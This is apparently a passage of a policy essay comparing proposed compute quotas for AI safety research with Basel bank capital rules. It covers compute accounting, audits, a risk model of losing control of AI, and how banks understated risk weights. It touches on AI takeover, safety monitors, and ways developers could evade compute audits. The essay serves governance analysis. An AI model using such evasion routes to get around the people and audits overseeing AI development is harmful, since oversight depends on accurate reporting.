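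The 25% comes from nuclear power. The author cites sources that put safety at 20–30% of a plant's capital cost, at the lower bound, and takes the midpoint. The trigger rests on a comparison of disasters. Chernobyl did about $700 billion of damage, while the author puts the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3–6 billion. The author then assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points on the index:

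$$\frac{205-169}{5} \approx 7 \text{ doublings} \qquad\qquad \$3\text{–}6\text{ billion} \times 2^{7.2} \approx \$440\text{–}880\text{ billion}$$

So the worst AI attack would match Chernobyl at roughly 205. The author admits the doubling rule is heavily simplified and inaccurate. The rule starts from a single incident, and the damage from one hack depends at least as much on the victim as on the model.

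A more basic problem with the nuclear figure is that the 20–30% is the cost of meeting a safety standard. Nuclear regulators require a plant to withstand particular accidents, and the spending on cooling systems and containment follows from that. If the percentage were itself the standard, an operator could meet it by spending a quarter of its budget on safety equipment that didn't work. Most of the nuclear spending also bought known equipment, whereas AI developers would be paying for research that might fail.

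The author concedes that 25% is obviously not enough so close to AI that outperforms top human experts, a level the AI Futures Project's model places at about 210. The argument for 25% is political, since companies might accept a moderate commitment and it would set a precedent for stricter ones.

### Keeping accounts of compute

Any of these rules requires knowing how a company uses its compute. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that audited disclosures should therefore come before the limits. Even a rule that isn't about compute, such as a delay before a company uses a new model internally, is easy to break on machines nobody monitors.

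In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how the accounts might work. The company would first log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, how long it ran, and what type of chip and what code or data it used. If an AI agent started the job, the log would link the job to the agent.

The company would next convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and classify the jobs, using AI and human reviewers. Any job that helped make models more capable would count as capabilities work, even if it also improved safety. Chips that were switched off or waiting for work would be recorded as idle.

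It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects outside the capabilities category. Larger projects would be more likely to be chosen. Dean and Larsen want the figures published where false reporting carries a penalty. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California already requires and moving later to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. An independent auditor would verify the disclosure.

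The example accounts below don't show any company's real figures. The second column comes from the blog edition of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) and shows a company that has moved compute away from capabilities.

| Use of compute | Without a limit | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitors that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities work, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
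| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

This reverses the safety share by limiting capabilities work and letting the company choose what to do with the rest. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that with a 15% cap from January 2027, AI research by AI systems would start to accelerate sharply a year later than it would without one. They think a year would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

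Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak for a company with a strong reason to cheat. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with further measures. If that means 6% of all compute, the error would be tolerable under a 20% cap, but it could exceed the whole allowance under the AI Futures Project's minimums, which leave only 5% for capabilities.

Dean and Larsen worry mainly about misclassification, where capabilities work is recorded under another heading, and outside compute, where useful work happens on machines that the accounts don't cover. Either can happen without anyone lying. Staff may believe a project is safety research, and a partner's work may never enter the company's log. Dean and Larsen would therefore make companies state that they aren't doing either. A court or regulator could punish a false statement, but an auditor would still struggle to find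 compute that belongs to someone else.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a first step in this direction. The company plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and have them monitor measures such as how it allocates its compute. The plan is voluntary, and Anthropic could end it, as it ended its earlier commitments to pause.

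### What counts as safety work

A developer could meet a required safety share most easily by relabelling existing work as safety work, much as a bank can lower its capital requirement by having an asset classed as safer. If fixing faults that customers already complain about counted as safety work, the developer could meet its quota without doing anything to prevent catastrophes.

A required share could be much easier to meet if monitoring counted as safety work. In August 2026 OpenAI said its new safety monitoring needed about 20% more compute (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If that applied to all its computing, monitoring would take up one-sixth of the new total and fill two-thirds of a 25% requirement. Monitoring may well be worthwhile, since it can stop a model that misbehaves today, but it wouldn't answer the research questions that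 Bengio and colleagues listed. A company also couldn't publish everything its monitoring records, because much of it would be private. The AI Futures Project's publication test therefore works better for research than for day-to-day protection.

Genuine safety research can also make models more capable. Training models on human feedback, for example, grew partly out of safety research and helped turn them into products people wanted to use. In modelling its minimums, the AI Futures Project assumes that the 25% for safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. The safety minimum would then double the effective compute going into capabilities, from 5% to 10%.

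In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition of capabilities work that exempts some narrow kinds of safety work and product development. Counting everything an AI company does would be the hardest definition to evade, but they reject it because it would leave no room for safety research or serving customers. In doubtful cases they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than exempt real capabilities work, and they largely ignore activities that need little compute.

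This caution has a drawback that a minimum safety share avoids. Safety research with useful side effects would fall under the cap and compete with ordinary capabilities research for scarce compute, probably often losing. A company could also meet the cap without doing any safety research, by using the rest of its compute for customers and product development. With a minimum, the more likely mistake is to count capabilities work as safety research. Using both limits, as the AI Futures Project does, reduces each problem but requires auditors to check two boundaries.

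Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, found a similar conflict in laws that apply only to models above a certain cost or amount of compute. Unclear accounting lets companies stay below the threshold, but counting everything can penalise a developer for compute it uses to reduce risk. They propose seven principles for accounting standards meant to limit gaming without discouraging work that reduces risk.

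### How much safety would the compute buy?

Even correctly labelled spending may achieve little. According to Bengio and colleagues, companies can get more capability by using more compute to train bigger models, but they can't solve the main safety problems that way. When Anthropic released its 6% figure, it said that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure the company's total effort, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A company short of good ideas or good researchers could meet a 25% quota by running large, uninformative experiments.

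A required share of spending would fit better than a share of compute in this respect, because it can also pay salaries. But the difference is shrinking as AI systems take over research. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Developers can increasingly use compute to do researchers' work as well as to run experiments, though the AI systems doing that work may need monitoring.

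Gan's model attempts to put numbers on the benefit. A single developer splits its compute between capability research (50%), safety research (5%) and customers (45%). At full speed it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. The danger of losing control of AI rises along the way, and safety knowledge reduces it:

$$\text{danger per month} = \left(h + k \times \text{speed of progress}\right) e^{-S} \qquad\qquad P = 1 - e^{-H}$$

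Here $h$ is the danger from having a model of a given capability for a month, $k$ is the danger from each step up in capability, and $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge. $H$ is the monthly danger added up over the whole period, and $P$ is the resulting probability of catastrophe. Both $h$ and $k$ change as models get more capable.

Safety knowledge accumulates faster with more compute, but with diminishing returns. If $s$ is the share of compute for safety, then

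$$\text{speed of learning} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{5\%}}$$

At the starting safety share of 5%, half of the learning happens without dedicated compute, for instance from studying models already in use. Doubling the share to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and almost tripling it to 14.8% speeds it up by 36%.

Gan starts with a 75% probability of catastrophe and lets customers give up 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive during the 18 months. A constant safety share of 14.8%, taken entirely from customers, reduces the probability to 57.7%. The probability falls further, to 51%, if the developer uses the safety compute early, beginning with more than a third of its compute on safety and returning to 5% halfway up the capability scale. If the initial probability is 25% instead, the same approach reduces it to 14%.

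These figures rest on assumptions, not measurements. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause at the start would reduce the probability to 40%, also from that example. In the 25% case, Gan scaled the effect of the pause to match. In both cases the early safety spending roughly halves $H$, largely because the model assumes that safety research works well. Gan describes the results as a conditional scenario.

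Other assumptions give much worse results. Gan also looks for a constant split that a regulator could fix before knowing how well safety research works, with the same limit on lost services. If the danger continues after the 18 months, this split leaves a 99% probability of catastrophe. The probability is 98% if safety research is weak, becomes less useful as models improve and also speeds up capabilities. Side effects on capabilities matter especially because they change how much service customers lose at a given share and how fast the frontier moves. Gan also assumes that a regulator can see and enforce every use of compute, which Dean and Larsen are trying to make possible.

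The model is more useful for comparing where the compute should come from. Taking it from customers leaves the pace of development unchanged, while taking it from capability research delays each new level of capability. That delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up but makes customers wait longer for better models. At the 14.8% share, a unit of safety compute taken from capability research reduces the danger by 25% more than a unit taken from customers. Whether that justifies the delay depends partly on how much capability research the developer does. In Gan's calculations, capability research becomes the better source in every case once it takes more than 64% of compute. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%,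 but it supports the AI Futures Project's approach of protecting customers and cutting capability research.

Gan and the AI Futures Project disagree more sharply about timing. In Gan's model, the developer spends the most on safety at the start, because early knowledge reduces all the danger that follows. The AI Futures Project would begin with a small share and raise it, and it most wants extra time near the end, when more capable AI could help with the research. Gan's model allows for this possibility, but a developer in it should shift compute from customers to safety over time only if safety research becomes more than three times as productive over the 18 months. Nobody has measured how fast that productivity is changing, so a regulator that fixed a schedule of rising shares today would be guessing.

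## How have banks made their risk look smaller than it is?

A company that has to meet a requirement based on its own figures can change the figures instead of its conduct. Banks have faced such a requirement since Basel I. Anything that shrinks a bank's risk-weighted assets raises its capital ratio, and banks have shrunk them by buying assets whose official weight is too low and by estimating low weights with their own models. They have also made the ratio look better by choosing which losses and risks to report. Economists use the term "regulatory arbitrage" for rearranging a business to reduce a requirement without reducing the risk behind it.

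### Assets with the wrong weight

Basel I had only five risk weights, from 0% to 100%, and company loans got 100%. Loans to a solid manufacturer and a struggling airline both needed 8 of capital per 100 lent, but the airline paid more interest. Critics soon objected that this encouraged banks to pick the riskier borrowers within each class (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021, *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*). The example bank could have replaced its entire 300 of company lending with riskier loans and still needed only 24 of capital.

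Banks also made their risk look smaller through securitisation, in which a bank bundles mortgages and sells claims on them in order of priority, so that the lowest-ranking holders lose money first. Rating agencies rated many of the top-ranking claims AAA, which gave them a standard weight of 20% under Basel II. If the example bank swapped its 300 of mortgages, weighted at 50%, for AAA claims on similar mortgages, the capital it needed against them would fall from 12 to 4.8. The top-ranking claims are safer than the underlying mortgages, but the agencies badly underestimated how many mortgages could fail together. Behn and colleagues cite an argument by the economist Viral Acharya that the low weights led so many banks to buy mortgage securities that the securities became a danger to the whole system.

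Some banks moved loans elsewhere but kept the risk, because they guaranteed the investors who bought the loans. *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) cites research showing that banks designed such guarantees to reduce their capital requirements, and that banks with less capital did so more.

Government debt is the extreme case, with a risk weight of 0%. European Union rules gave that weight to member governments' debt in their own currency, including Greece's. In 2012, private holders of Greek government bonds gave up more than half of the face value.

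### How an estimate becomes a capital requirement

Basel II was meant to fix Basel I's crude risk classes by letting large banks estimate the risk of each borrower. The bank estimates the probability that the borrower will default within a year, and a formula set by the Basel Committee converts that estimate into a risk weight. Under the simpler "foundation" version, the rules supply the formula's other inputs. Under the "advanced" version, the bank also estimates how much it would lose in a default and how much the borrower would owe by then.

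The committee explains the formula in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005). If $PD$ is the bank's estimate for a normal year, the formula first converts it into a default probability for a terrible year, one so bad that only one year in a thousand would be worse:

$$PD_{\text{bad}} = N\!\left(\frac{G(PD) + \sqrt{R}\;G(0.999)}{\sqrt{1-R}}\right)$$

$N$ is the normal distribution function, $G$ is its inverse, and $R$ measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together. The capital needed per unit lent is then

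$$K = LGD \times (PD_{\text{bad}} - PD) \times m$$

where $LGD$ is the share of the loan that the bank loses in a default and $m$ adjusts for the length of the loan. The formula subtracts $PD$ because provisions, not capital, should cover expected losses. Dividing $K$ by 8% gives the risk weight.

For a large company with an estimated default probability of 0.38%, the median in the German data discussed below, the formula raises the probability to about 8.3% in the terrible year. Assuming the standard loss of 45% on default, the bank needs capital of about 3.6% of the loan. Adjusting for a term of two and a half years and adding Basel II's general 6% uplift brings this to 5.2%, which is a risk weight of 65%.

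On the same assumptions, lowering the estimated default probability from 1% to 0.33% cuts the risk weight from about 98% to about 60%. Suppose the example bank's models produce weights of 60% for its company loans and 15% for its mortgages.

| Asset | Amount | Model-based weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 400 | 0% | 0 |
| Mortgages | 300 | 15% | 45 |
| Company loans | 300 | 60% | 180 |
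| Total | 1,000 | | 225 |

Risk-weighted assets have fallen from 450 to 225, which cuts the capital needed at 8% from 36 to 18. The bank has the same borrowers and the same 36 of capital, but its capital ratio has risen from 8% to 16%. It could lend companies another 375 without raising any capital. Or, since Basel II had no leverage ratio, it could pay 18 to its shareholders, after which a loss of 2% of its assets would make it insolvent.

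None of this is wrong if only one in 300 of the bank's company borrowers actually defaults each year, so researchers have tried to find out whether borrowers default as often as the models predict.

### Estimates against defaults in Germany

The fullest test is Behn and colleagues' 2022 study in the *Journal of Finance*, which uses the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of 1,603 banks, 45 chose to use internal models. They switched their loans over in batches because supervisors had to approve the models for each portfolio first. For several years, therefore, two banks could lend to the same company and both estimate its chance of defaulting within a year, while only one bank's estimate determined how much capital it had to hold against the loan.

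For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22–29% lower. Correcting the median estimate by that much would raise the capital requirement by 12.5–17.5%.

The estimates were also lower than the actual default rates. Between 2008 and 2012, the banks reported an average default probability of 1.8% for loans under the models, and 2.6% of these loans defaulted. For their other loans, they reported 2.6%, and 2.2% defaulted. In a 2016 working paper, Behn and colleagues put the underprediction at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The recession alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two groups of loans, because it should have affected both and the gap lasted through the recovery.

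The borrowers that looked safest accounted for most of the missing capital. The table divides the loans under the models into four equal groups.

| Reported default probability | Actual defaults as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per 100 of unsecured loans, from the estimate | Capital per 100, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 0.1% | Almost 10 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
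| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | 13.5 | 14.3 |

The banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital in total, 76% more than the rules required for these loans. The safest-looking quarter accounted for €24.4 billion of that.

The interest rates suggest that the banks knew they were understating the risk of loans under the models. They charged an average of 8.8% on these loans and 7.9% on the others, although they told supervisors that the first group was safer. Supervisors did not see the interest rates. The researchers inferred the rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only 11,759 yearly loan records, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison of defaults.

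The underestimation was concentrated in new loans. When an existing loan moved to the new system, its estimated default probability did not change significantly. But by 2010, banks were underestimating default probabilities by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before.

This could happen innocently. If several banks compete for a borrower, the one with the most optimistic model may offer the best terms and win, so each bank ends up with the borrowers whose risk its model underestimates. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out, and they stress that they are not alleging outright fraud. But competition doesn't explain why the winning bank would charge more interest. Whatever the motive, the bank had less capital than the rules intended.

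A rule meant to make banks safer gave the biggest ones a cost advantage and more room to grow. The banks that adopted models increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others, which were mostly small and could not afford the systems.

### Better measurement or manipulation?

A bank can report lower risk weights without cheating. The Basel Committee set its formula so that banks using models would need slightly less capital on average, to compensate them for the cost of adopting the system. A better model should also give some borrowers lower weights than a crude risk class did.

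Mariathasan and Merrouche tried to separate four explanations by testing them on data from 115 banks in 21 rich countries between 2004 and 2010. After supervisors approved a bank's models, its risk-weighted assets fell from an average of 51.5% of total assets to 48.6%. That was enough to raise the average bank's capital ratio from 10.57% to 11.21%. This change is far smaller than the example bank's, though the average covers banks that used models for only part of their assets.

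| Explanation | What should follow | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Banks moved into safer assets | The fall disappears after allowing for the mix of loans | It became statistically insignificant overall, in a much smaller sample, but remained at banks short of capital |
| Models measured risk better | Banks can reduce capital without becoming more fragile | Before banks failed or needed rescue, their weights rose, but not if they were already using models |
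| Models contained honest mistakes | Banks with falling weights make more bad loans | Bad loans did not rise at banks short of capital |
| Banks manipulated the weights | The fall is larger at banks short of capital and smaller under close supervision | Both were true |

The test for honest mistakes is the weakest because, as Mariathasan and Merrouche acknowledge, a bank that hides risk may also be slow to admit that a loan has gone bad. The results on supervision are harder to explain without manipulation. Risk weights fell less where external auditors had stronger duties, such as reporting misconduct to the supervisor, and fell more where a country's supervisors had to watch many banks that used models. Mariathasan and Merrouche conclude that manipulation is the only one of the four explanations that fits all their results, though the others may have contributed.

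Another approach is to have several banks assess the risk of the same borrowers, as the Basel Committee did with 32 large international banks in *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013). The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky they were. They agreed most about companies and least about governments. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10%, the differences could move the ratio by as much as 2 percentage points in either direction, though most banks fell within a narrower range.

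This exercise shows how much discretion the banks had, but not how they used it. Some banks' estimates were higher than their peers', which a bank trying to save capital would avoid. The borrowers also rarely defaulted, so the banks had little data on which to base their estimates. The committee also compared the actual risk weights of more than 100 banks and found that most of the variation came from differences in what the banks owned. A European Banking Authority report on 89 banks, cited by Mariathasan and Merrouche, likewise left almost 30% of the variation unexplained by such fundamentals. Honest disagreement must account for some of that 30%.

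*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) found that banks with less capital reported less risk for the same borrowers. The study used data from 15 banks on American syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly, so that each has to estimate the same borrower's default probability. Estimates from a bank with little capital and one with plenty could differ by as much as a percentage point, which for a typical loan could change risk-weighted assets by 33%.

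Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time and found that it reported lower risk when its capital was lower. This can't be explained by a fixed difference between banks, such as some being bolder and so both holding less capital and seeing less danger. Plosser and Santos also found that the risk estimates made by banks short of capital did less to explain the interest rates those banks charged. Those banks seem to have priced loans using information they left out of their reports. More recently, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, used similar American data and linked disagreement between banks about risk to their models and private information as well as their incentives.

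The studies disagree about which borrowers' risk banks understate most. Behn and colleagues found the largest understatement among the safest-looking borrowers, and explained that a small cut in a low estimate saves a lot of capital. Plosser and Santos found that banks short of capital understated risk most for risky borrowers, and explained that a high estimate needs a bigger cut to save the same amount. The two studies measure the gap differently, but if the same formula can explain either pattern, the pattern is weak evidence of motive. Studies also disagree about whether the gap is wider when banks have more discretion. In Germany, the gap between risk weights and losses was wider under the advanced version of the rules, where banks estimate more of the inputs. Mariathasan and Merrouche found no such difference, although few of the assets in their sample came under that version.

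No study measures how much of the difference between banks' average risk weights comes from manipulation. Most of it reflects real differences in their assets, and some of the rest is honest disagreement. But banks rate the same company as safer when they are short of capital, which better measurement can't explain. In Germany, banks with capital ratios up to 9.9% clearly underestimated defaults, while those above 16.7% overestimated them. Banks that earned most of their income from lending, and so had more to gain, also reported lower risk for the same borrowers. The largest of the German banks using models understated risk less than the others did.

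### Trading risk

Understated risk is easier to detect in trading than in lending, because trading losses appear every day while loans take years to go bad. For trading, banks report a value-at-risk, the loss they expect to exceed on only one day in a hundred. With 63 trading days in a quarter, a bank whose estimates are accurate should exceed it 0.63 times a quarter on average, however risky its trading is.

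*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counted these breaches at large American, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013. The average was 0.54 a quarter, close to what it should be, but the rate rose from 0.09 before the financial crisis to 1.52 in 2007–09. Market turmoil explains part of the rise. But when a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, even after accounting for conditions across all banks at the time.

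Begley and colleagues tested whether a bank's model might just happen to fail when its equity falls. Regulators multiply a bank's value-at-risk by three to set its capital requirement, and raise the multiplier in steps, up to four, once the bank has had five breaches in a year. The fifth breach also brings closer scrutiny. A bank therefore has a strong reason to avoid a fifth breach, but less reason to avoid further ones because it already faces much of the penalty. Banks just past the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter as banks just short of it. A model's quality is unlikely to change so abruptly between four breaches and five. However, the study had only 497 quarterly observations, and most of the breaches came from the crisis.

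The multiplier alone is a mild deterrent. A bank that reports three-quarters of its true value-at-risk and has the maximum multiplier of 4 needs as much capital as an honest bank with the minimum of 3, because 0.75 × 4 = 3. Until it has enough breaches to raise its multiplier, it needs a quarter less. Regulators do apply the penalty. According to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*, breaches during the market turmoil of spring 2025 forced JPMorgan to hold billions of dollars more capital.

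Sizova, by contrast, found that banks were slightly more likely to report switching to a trading model that raised their capital requirement than to one that lowered it. But the models they switched to performed worse afterwards.

### Losses left out of the figures

A bank can also make its capital look larger than it is without changing the risk weights. Bond prices fall when interest rates rise, but if a bank classifies a bond as "held to maturity", it keeps the bond in its accounts at roughly what it paid, so the fall doesn't reduce its reported capital. Suppose the example bank's 400 of government bonds lose a tenth of their market value. The loss of 40 is more than its whole capital of 36, but the bank can still report a capital ratio of 8%. The bonds' 0% weight doesn't reflect this loss, because it covers only the risk that the government won't pay. The bank gets its money back if it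 can keep its depositors until the bonds mature, but if they leave first, it has to sell the bonds and report the loss, as Silicon Valley Bank found.

When interest rates rose sharply in 2022, American banks reclassified about $1 trillion of securities, according to *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* (2024). This limited the fall in their reported capital but left them just as exposed to rising rates. The most vulnerable banks even reduced their hedges, which would have paid out if rates rose further. *Underwater* (Fuster, Paligorova and Vickery, 2026) found that banks also avoided selling bonds at a loss, especially if their regulatory capital excluded unrealised losses. Reclassifying securities and holding on to bonds that have lost value can both be legal.

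Banks can also delay recognising bad loans. When the European Central Bank reviewed 25 German banks' books in 2013, the banks had to set aside about €3 billion more for losses on company loans. A bank can also report less risk in one part of its business to offset more risk in another. *A Comprehensive View on Risk Reporting*, a study based on supervisors' data, found that banks reported lower risk weights on their loans when their trading was riskier, especially when they were close to their capital minimum. A supervisor who checked only the trading desk would miss the lower weights on loans.

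### When gaming pays

Companies have a reason to game a measure that they produce themselves and that affects their costs. The German banks slightly overestimated the risk of loans where the estimate did not affect their capital requirements, and underestimated it where it did. Behn and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

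To understate its risk, a company also needs freedom to choose its methods and a supervisor who knows less than it does. Many banks run more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and supervisors approve the models one at a time. Each choice can be defensible even if they all make risk look smaller.

The rarer an event is, the longer a company can understate its probability before the error shows. Suppose a model gives each of 100 companies a default probability of 0.06% when the true figure is 0.53%, as it was for the safest-looking German loans. If defaults are independent, there will be none in 59% of years, and the supervisor will have no reason to object.

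Banks also have more reason to understate risk when the saving comes now and the penalty comes later or not at all. Plosser and Santos point out that there was no set penalty for a poor credit model. A bank in trouble gains most from the delay, because it finds raising capital hardest and may hope to recover before anyone notices. Begley and colleagues found that the link between low equity and understated risk was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress, so banks' risk reports were least reliable when supervisors most needed them.

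Taking the models away from banks would remove some of these opportunities, and Mariathasan and Merrouche suggest regulators might calculate the inputs themselves. Behn and colleagues doubt this would be enough. Once banks knew the supervisor's model, they could look for borrowers whose risk it underestimated and lend to them, much as they did with Basel I's fixed weights.

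## What does the leverage ratio fix, and what does it distort?

A leverage ratio doesn't depend on a bank's risk estimates, so a bank can't reduce its requirement by lowering those estimates. But the requirement doesn't rise with actual risk either, so a bank bound by the leverage ratio can swap safe assets for risky ones without needing more capital.

### Why ignoring the report can make it more honest

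*Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction* (Blum, 2008) models a supervisor with limited power to identify or punish banks that understate their risk. To illustrate, suppose that 36 was the right requirement for the example bank, whose models cut it to 18.

1. By understating its risk, the bank saves 18 of capital. Its owners then have only 18 to lose, and creditors or the state bear any loss beyond that.
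2. A penalty could cancel the gain, but the supervisor may discover the truth only when the losses arrive. If the bank starts with 18 and loses 15, a fine can take at most 3.
3. A 3% leverage ratio requires capital of 30 whatever the bank reports, so understating its risk now saves 6 instead of 18.
4. The owners also have 12 more of their own money at stake, so gambling with other people's money is less attractive. After a loss of 15, the bank still has 15 left, and the supervisor can impose a fine that hurts.

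At a leverage ratio of 3.6%, a bank would not reduce its required capital by lying about its risk. The fourth step is Shavell's judgment-proof problem again, since the threat of a penalty deters only someone who can pay it.

The leverage ratio can force honest banks to hold more capital than they need. If the models were right and 18 was enough, the bank would still have to raise its capital to 30. Blum's case for the leverage ratio depends on weak supervision, and a supervisor who could reliably catch and punish false reports would need it less.

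### The example bank under three requirements

The output floor keeps the risk weights but stops a bank's models from taking its total below 72.5% of the standard figure. The example bank's risk-weighted assets are 450 under standard weights and 225 under its models, so its three requirements are:

$$\text{models: } 8\% \times 225 = 18 \qquad \text{floor: } 8\% \times 72.5\% \times 450 = 26.1 \qquad \text{leverage: } 3\% \times 1{,}000 = 30$$

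The bank must meet the highest requirement, so the leverage ratio sets how much capital it needs. The table also shows what happens if the bank has only the minimum under each rule and loses 25, and how much capital each rule requires if the bank moves 200 from government bonds into company loans.

| Rule | Capital required | Left after a loss of 25 | Required after moving 200 into company loans |
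|---|---|---|---|
| Internal models | 18 | −7 (insolvent) | 27.6 |
| Output floor | 26.1 | 1.1 | 37.7 |
| Leverage ratio | 30 | 5 | 30 |

Under the models alone, the loss would bankrupt the bank. The last column shows the opposite problem. The bank now has 500 of company loans instead of 300, but its total assets haven't changed, so the leverage ratio still requires 30. The requirement under the models is now 27.6, which is below 30, so without an output floor the extra risk wouldn't raise the bank's capital requirement. With the floor, the requirement rises to 37.7, more than the 36 its shareholders have supplied.

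The floor reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. The bank could still move about 67 from bonds to company loans before the floor required more than 30 of capital. Without the floor, it could move 250.

Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang examined this trade-off in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*. In their model, banks constrained by the leverage ratio take more risk, but the extra capital more than offsets the added risk. Their data on European Union banks were consistent with this, and they estimated that a leverage requirement would make highly leveraged banks less likely to get into distress.

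The example bank shows when extra capital might not outweigh extra risk. Under the bank's own models, moving the 200 raises the capital it needs by 9.6, less than the 12 the leverage ratio has already added. Under the full standard weights, however, the bank would need 52 after the move, so 30 would fall far short. Extra capital can outweigh extra risk only if another rule, such as the output floor, limits how much risk the bank adds.

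### Why the Basel rules keep all three

American regulators explain in the Federal Register's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025) why they combine risk-based capital requirements with a leverage ratio. Risk-based requirements give banks a reason to be prudent, because riskier assets need more capital. But experience has shown that these requirements may not be enough on their own. A leverage ratio helps when banks underestimate a risk, when the rules understate it, or when it is hard to measure.

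Each rule covers a weakness in another. The output floor limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using overly optimistic models, but it relies on the standard weights, which gave Greek government debt a weight of 0%. The leverage ratio would have required some capital against Greek bonds, but just as much against German bonds, so risk weights were still needed to discourage banks from buying riskier bonds for higher returns.

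The regulators want the leverage ratio to be a backstop that rarely decides a bank's requirement, though some commenters on their rule wanted it to count as much as the risk-based requirements, or more. One argued that a leverage ratio must bind in some cases to have any effect. Blum's argument offers some support for this, because a leverage ratio reduces what a bank saves by filing a false report only if it requires more capital than that report would. But it doesn't have to bind on honest banks, so it could work well and still seem to have no effect on most of them.

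### Which ratio predicts failure?

If risk weights measured risk well, the risk-based ratio should predict bank failures better than the leverage ratio. In calm conditions it sometimes does. An earlier version of Mariathasan and Merrouche's study followed 589 banks in 16 countries. Between 2007 and 2010, 178 of these banks went bankrupt, merged under pressure, or needed nationalisation or public capital. Mariathasan and Merrouche tested which ratios would have identified those 178 banks in advance.

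| Date of the ratios | Risk-based ratio | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2005, when few expected a crisis | Predicted failure | Did not |
| End of 2006, when trouble was more visible | Did not | Predicted failure |

Mariathasan and Merrouche infer that risk weights carry information, but that banks under stress manipulate them to look stronger. Consistent with this, the two ratios performed about equally among banks in countries that adopted Basel II late, mainly the United States, Japan and South Korea.

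The timing fits less well, because European law allowed banks to use internal models for credit risk only from 2007, so those models can't have set the official ratios at the end of 2006. But banks could already lower their risk weights through securitisation and guarantees. The comparison also uses data from two year-ends before a single crisis, and most of the 178 banks count as failures because governments chose to recapitalise them.

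Other studies mostly favour the leverage ratio for large banks in that crisis. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England looked at 33 large international banks in 2011 and found that their risk-based ratios gave no useful warning of distress. In a 2012 speech, *The Dog and the Frisbee*, Haldane and Vasileios Madouros reported that the leverage ratio was a better predictor than risk-based ratios among about 100 large global banks. They argued that simple rules can outperform complex ones when data on rare events is scarce. Two studies that Mariathasan and Merrouche cite found the two ratios about equally good predictors for American banks over longer periods.

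In his 2011 work, Haldane also favoured measures based on share prices, which had signalled trouble earlier. Mariathasan and Merrouche could not confirm this in their larger sample, and found that markets had badly mispriced the banks' risk.

The leverage ratio seems to have been more reliable than the risk-weighted capital ratio when banks had the most reason to make their risk-weighted ratios look good, which is when a supervisor most needs a reliable figure. This does not make the leverage ratio a better measure of risk in general.

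### What a bank can still hide

Banks can manipulate a leverage ratio too. If the ratio is measured only on the last day of the quarter, a bank can shrink its balance sheet for that day, which critics call window dressing. The example bank could sell 200 of bonds on the last day, repay short-term lenders with the cash and reverse both deals the next morning. Its reported ratio would be 36 divided by 800, or 4.5%, instead of 3.6%. Averages make this harder, and the older US leverage ratio uses average assets for the quarter. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would similarly replace year-end values with annual averages for some of the figures used to set the surcharge, an extra capital requirement for the largest banks.

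Exemptions can do more damage. In March 2020, when the market for US government bonds (Treasuries) seized up, dealers were reluctant to buy more. The Federal Reserve responded by letting bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, leave Treasuries and deposits at the central bank out of their total exposure until the end of March 2021. If the example bank could leave out its 400 of government bonds, its exposure would fall to 600 and the leverage ratio would require 3% of that, or 18. The requirement based on its models is also 18, so the leverage ratio would no longer increase the capital it must hold.

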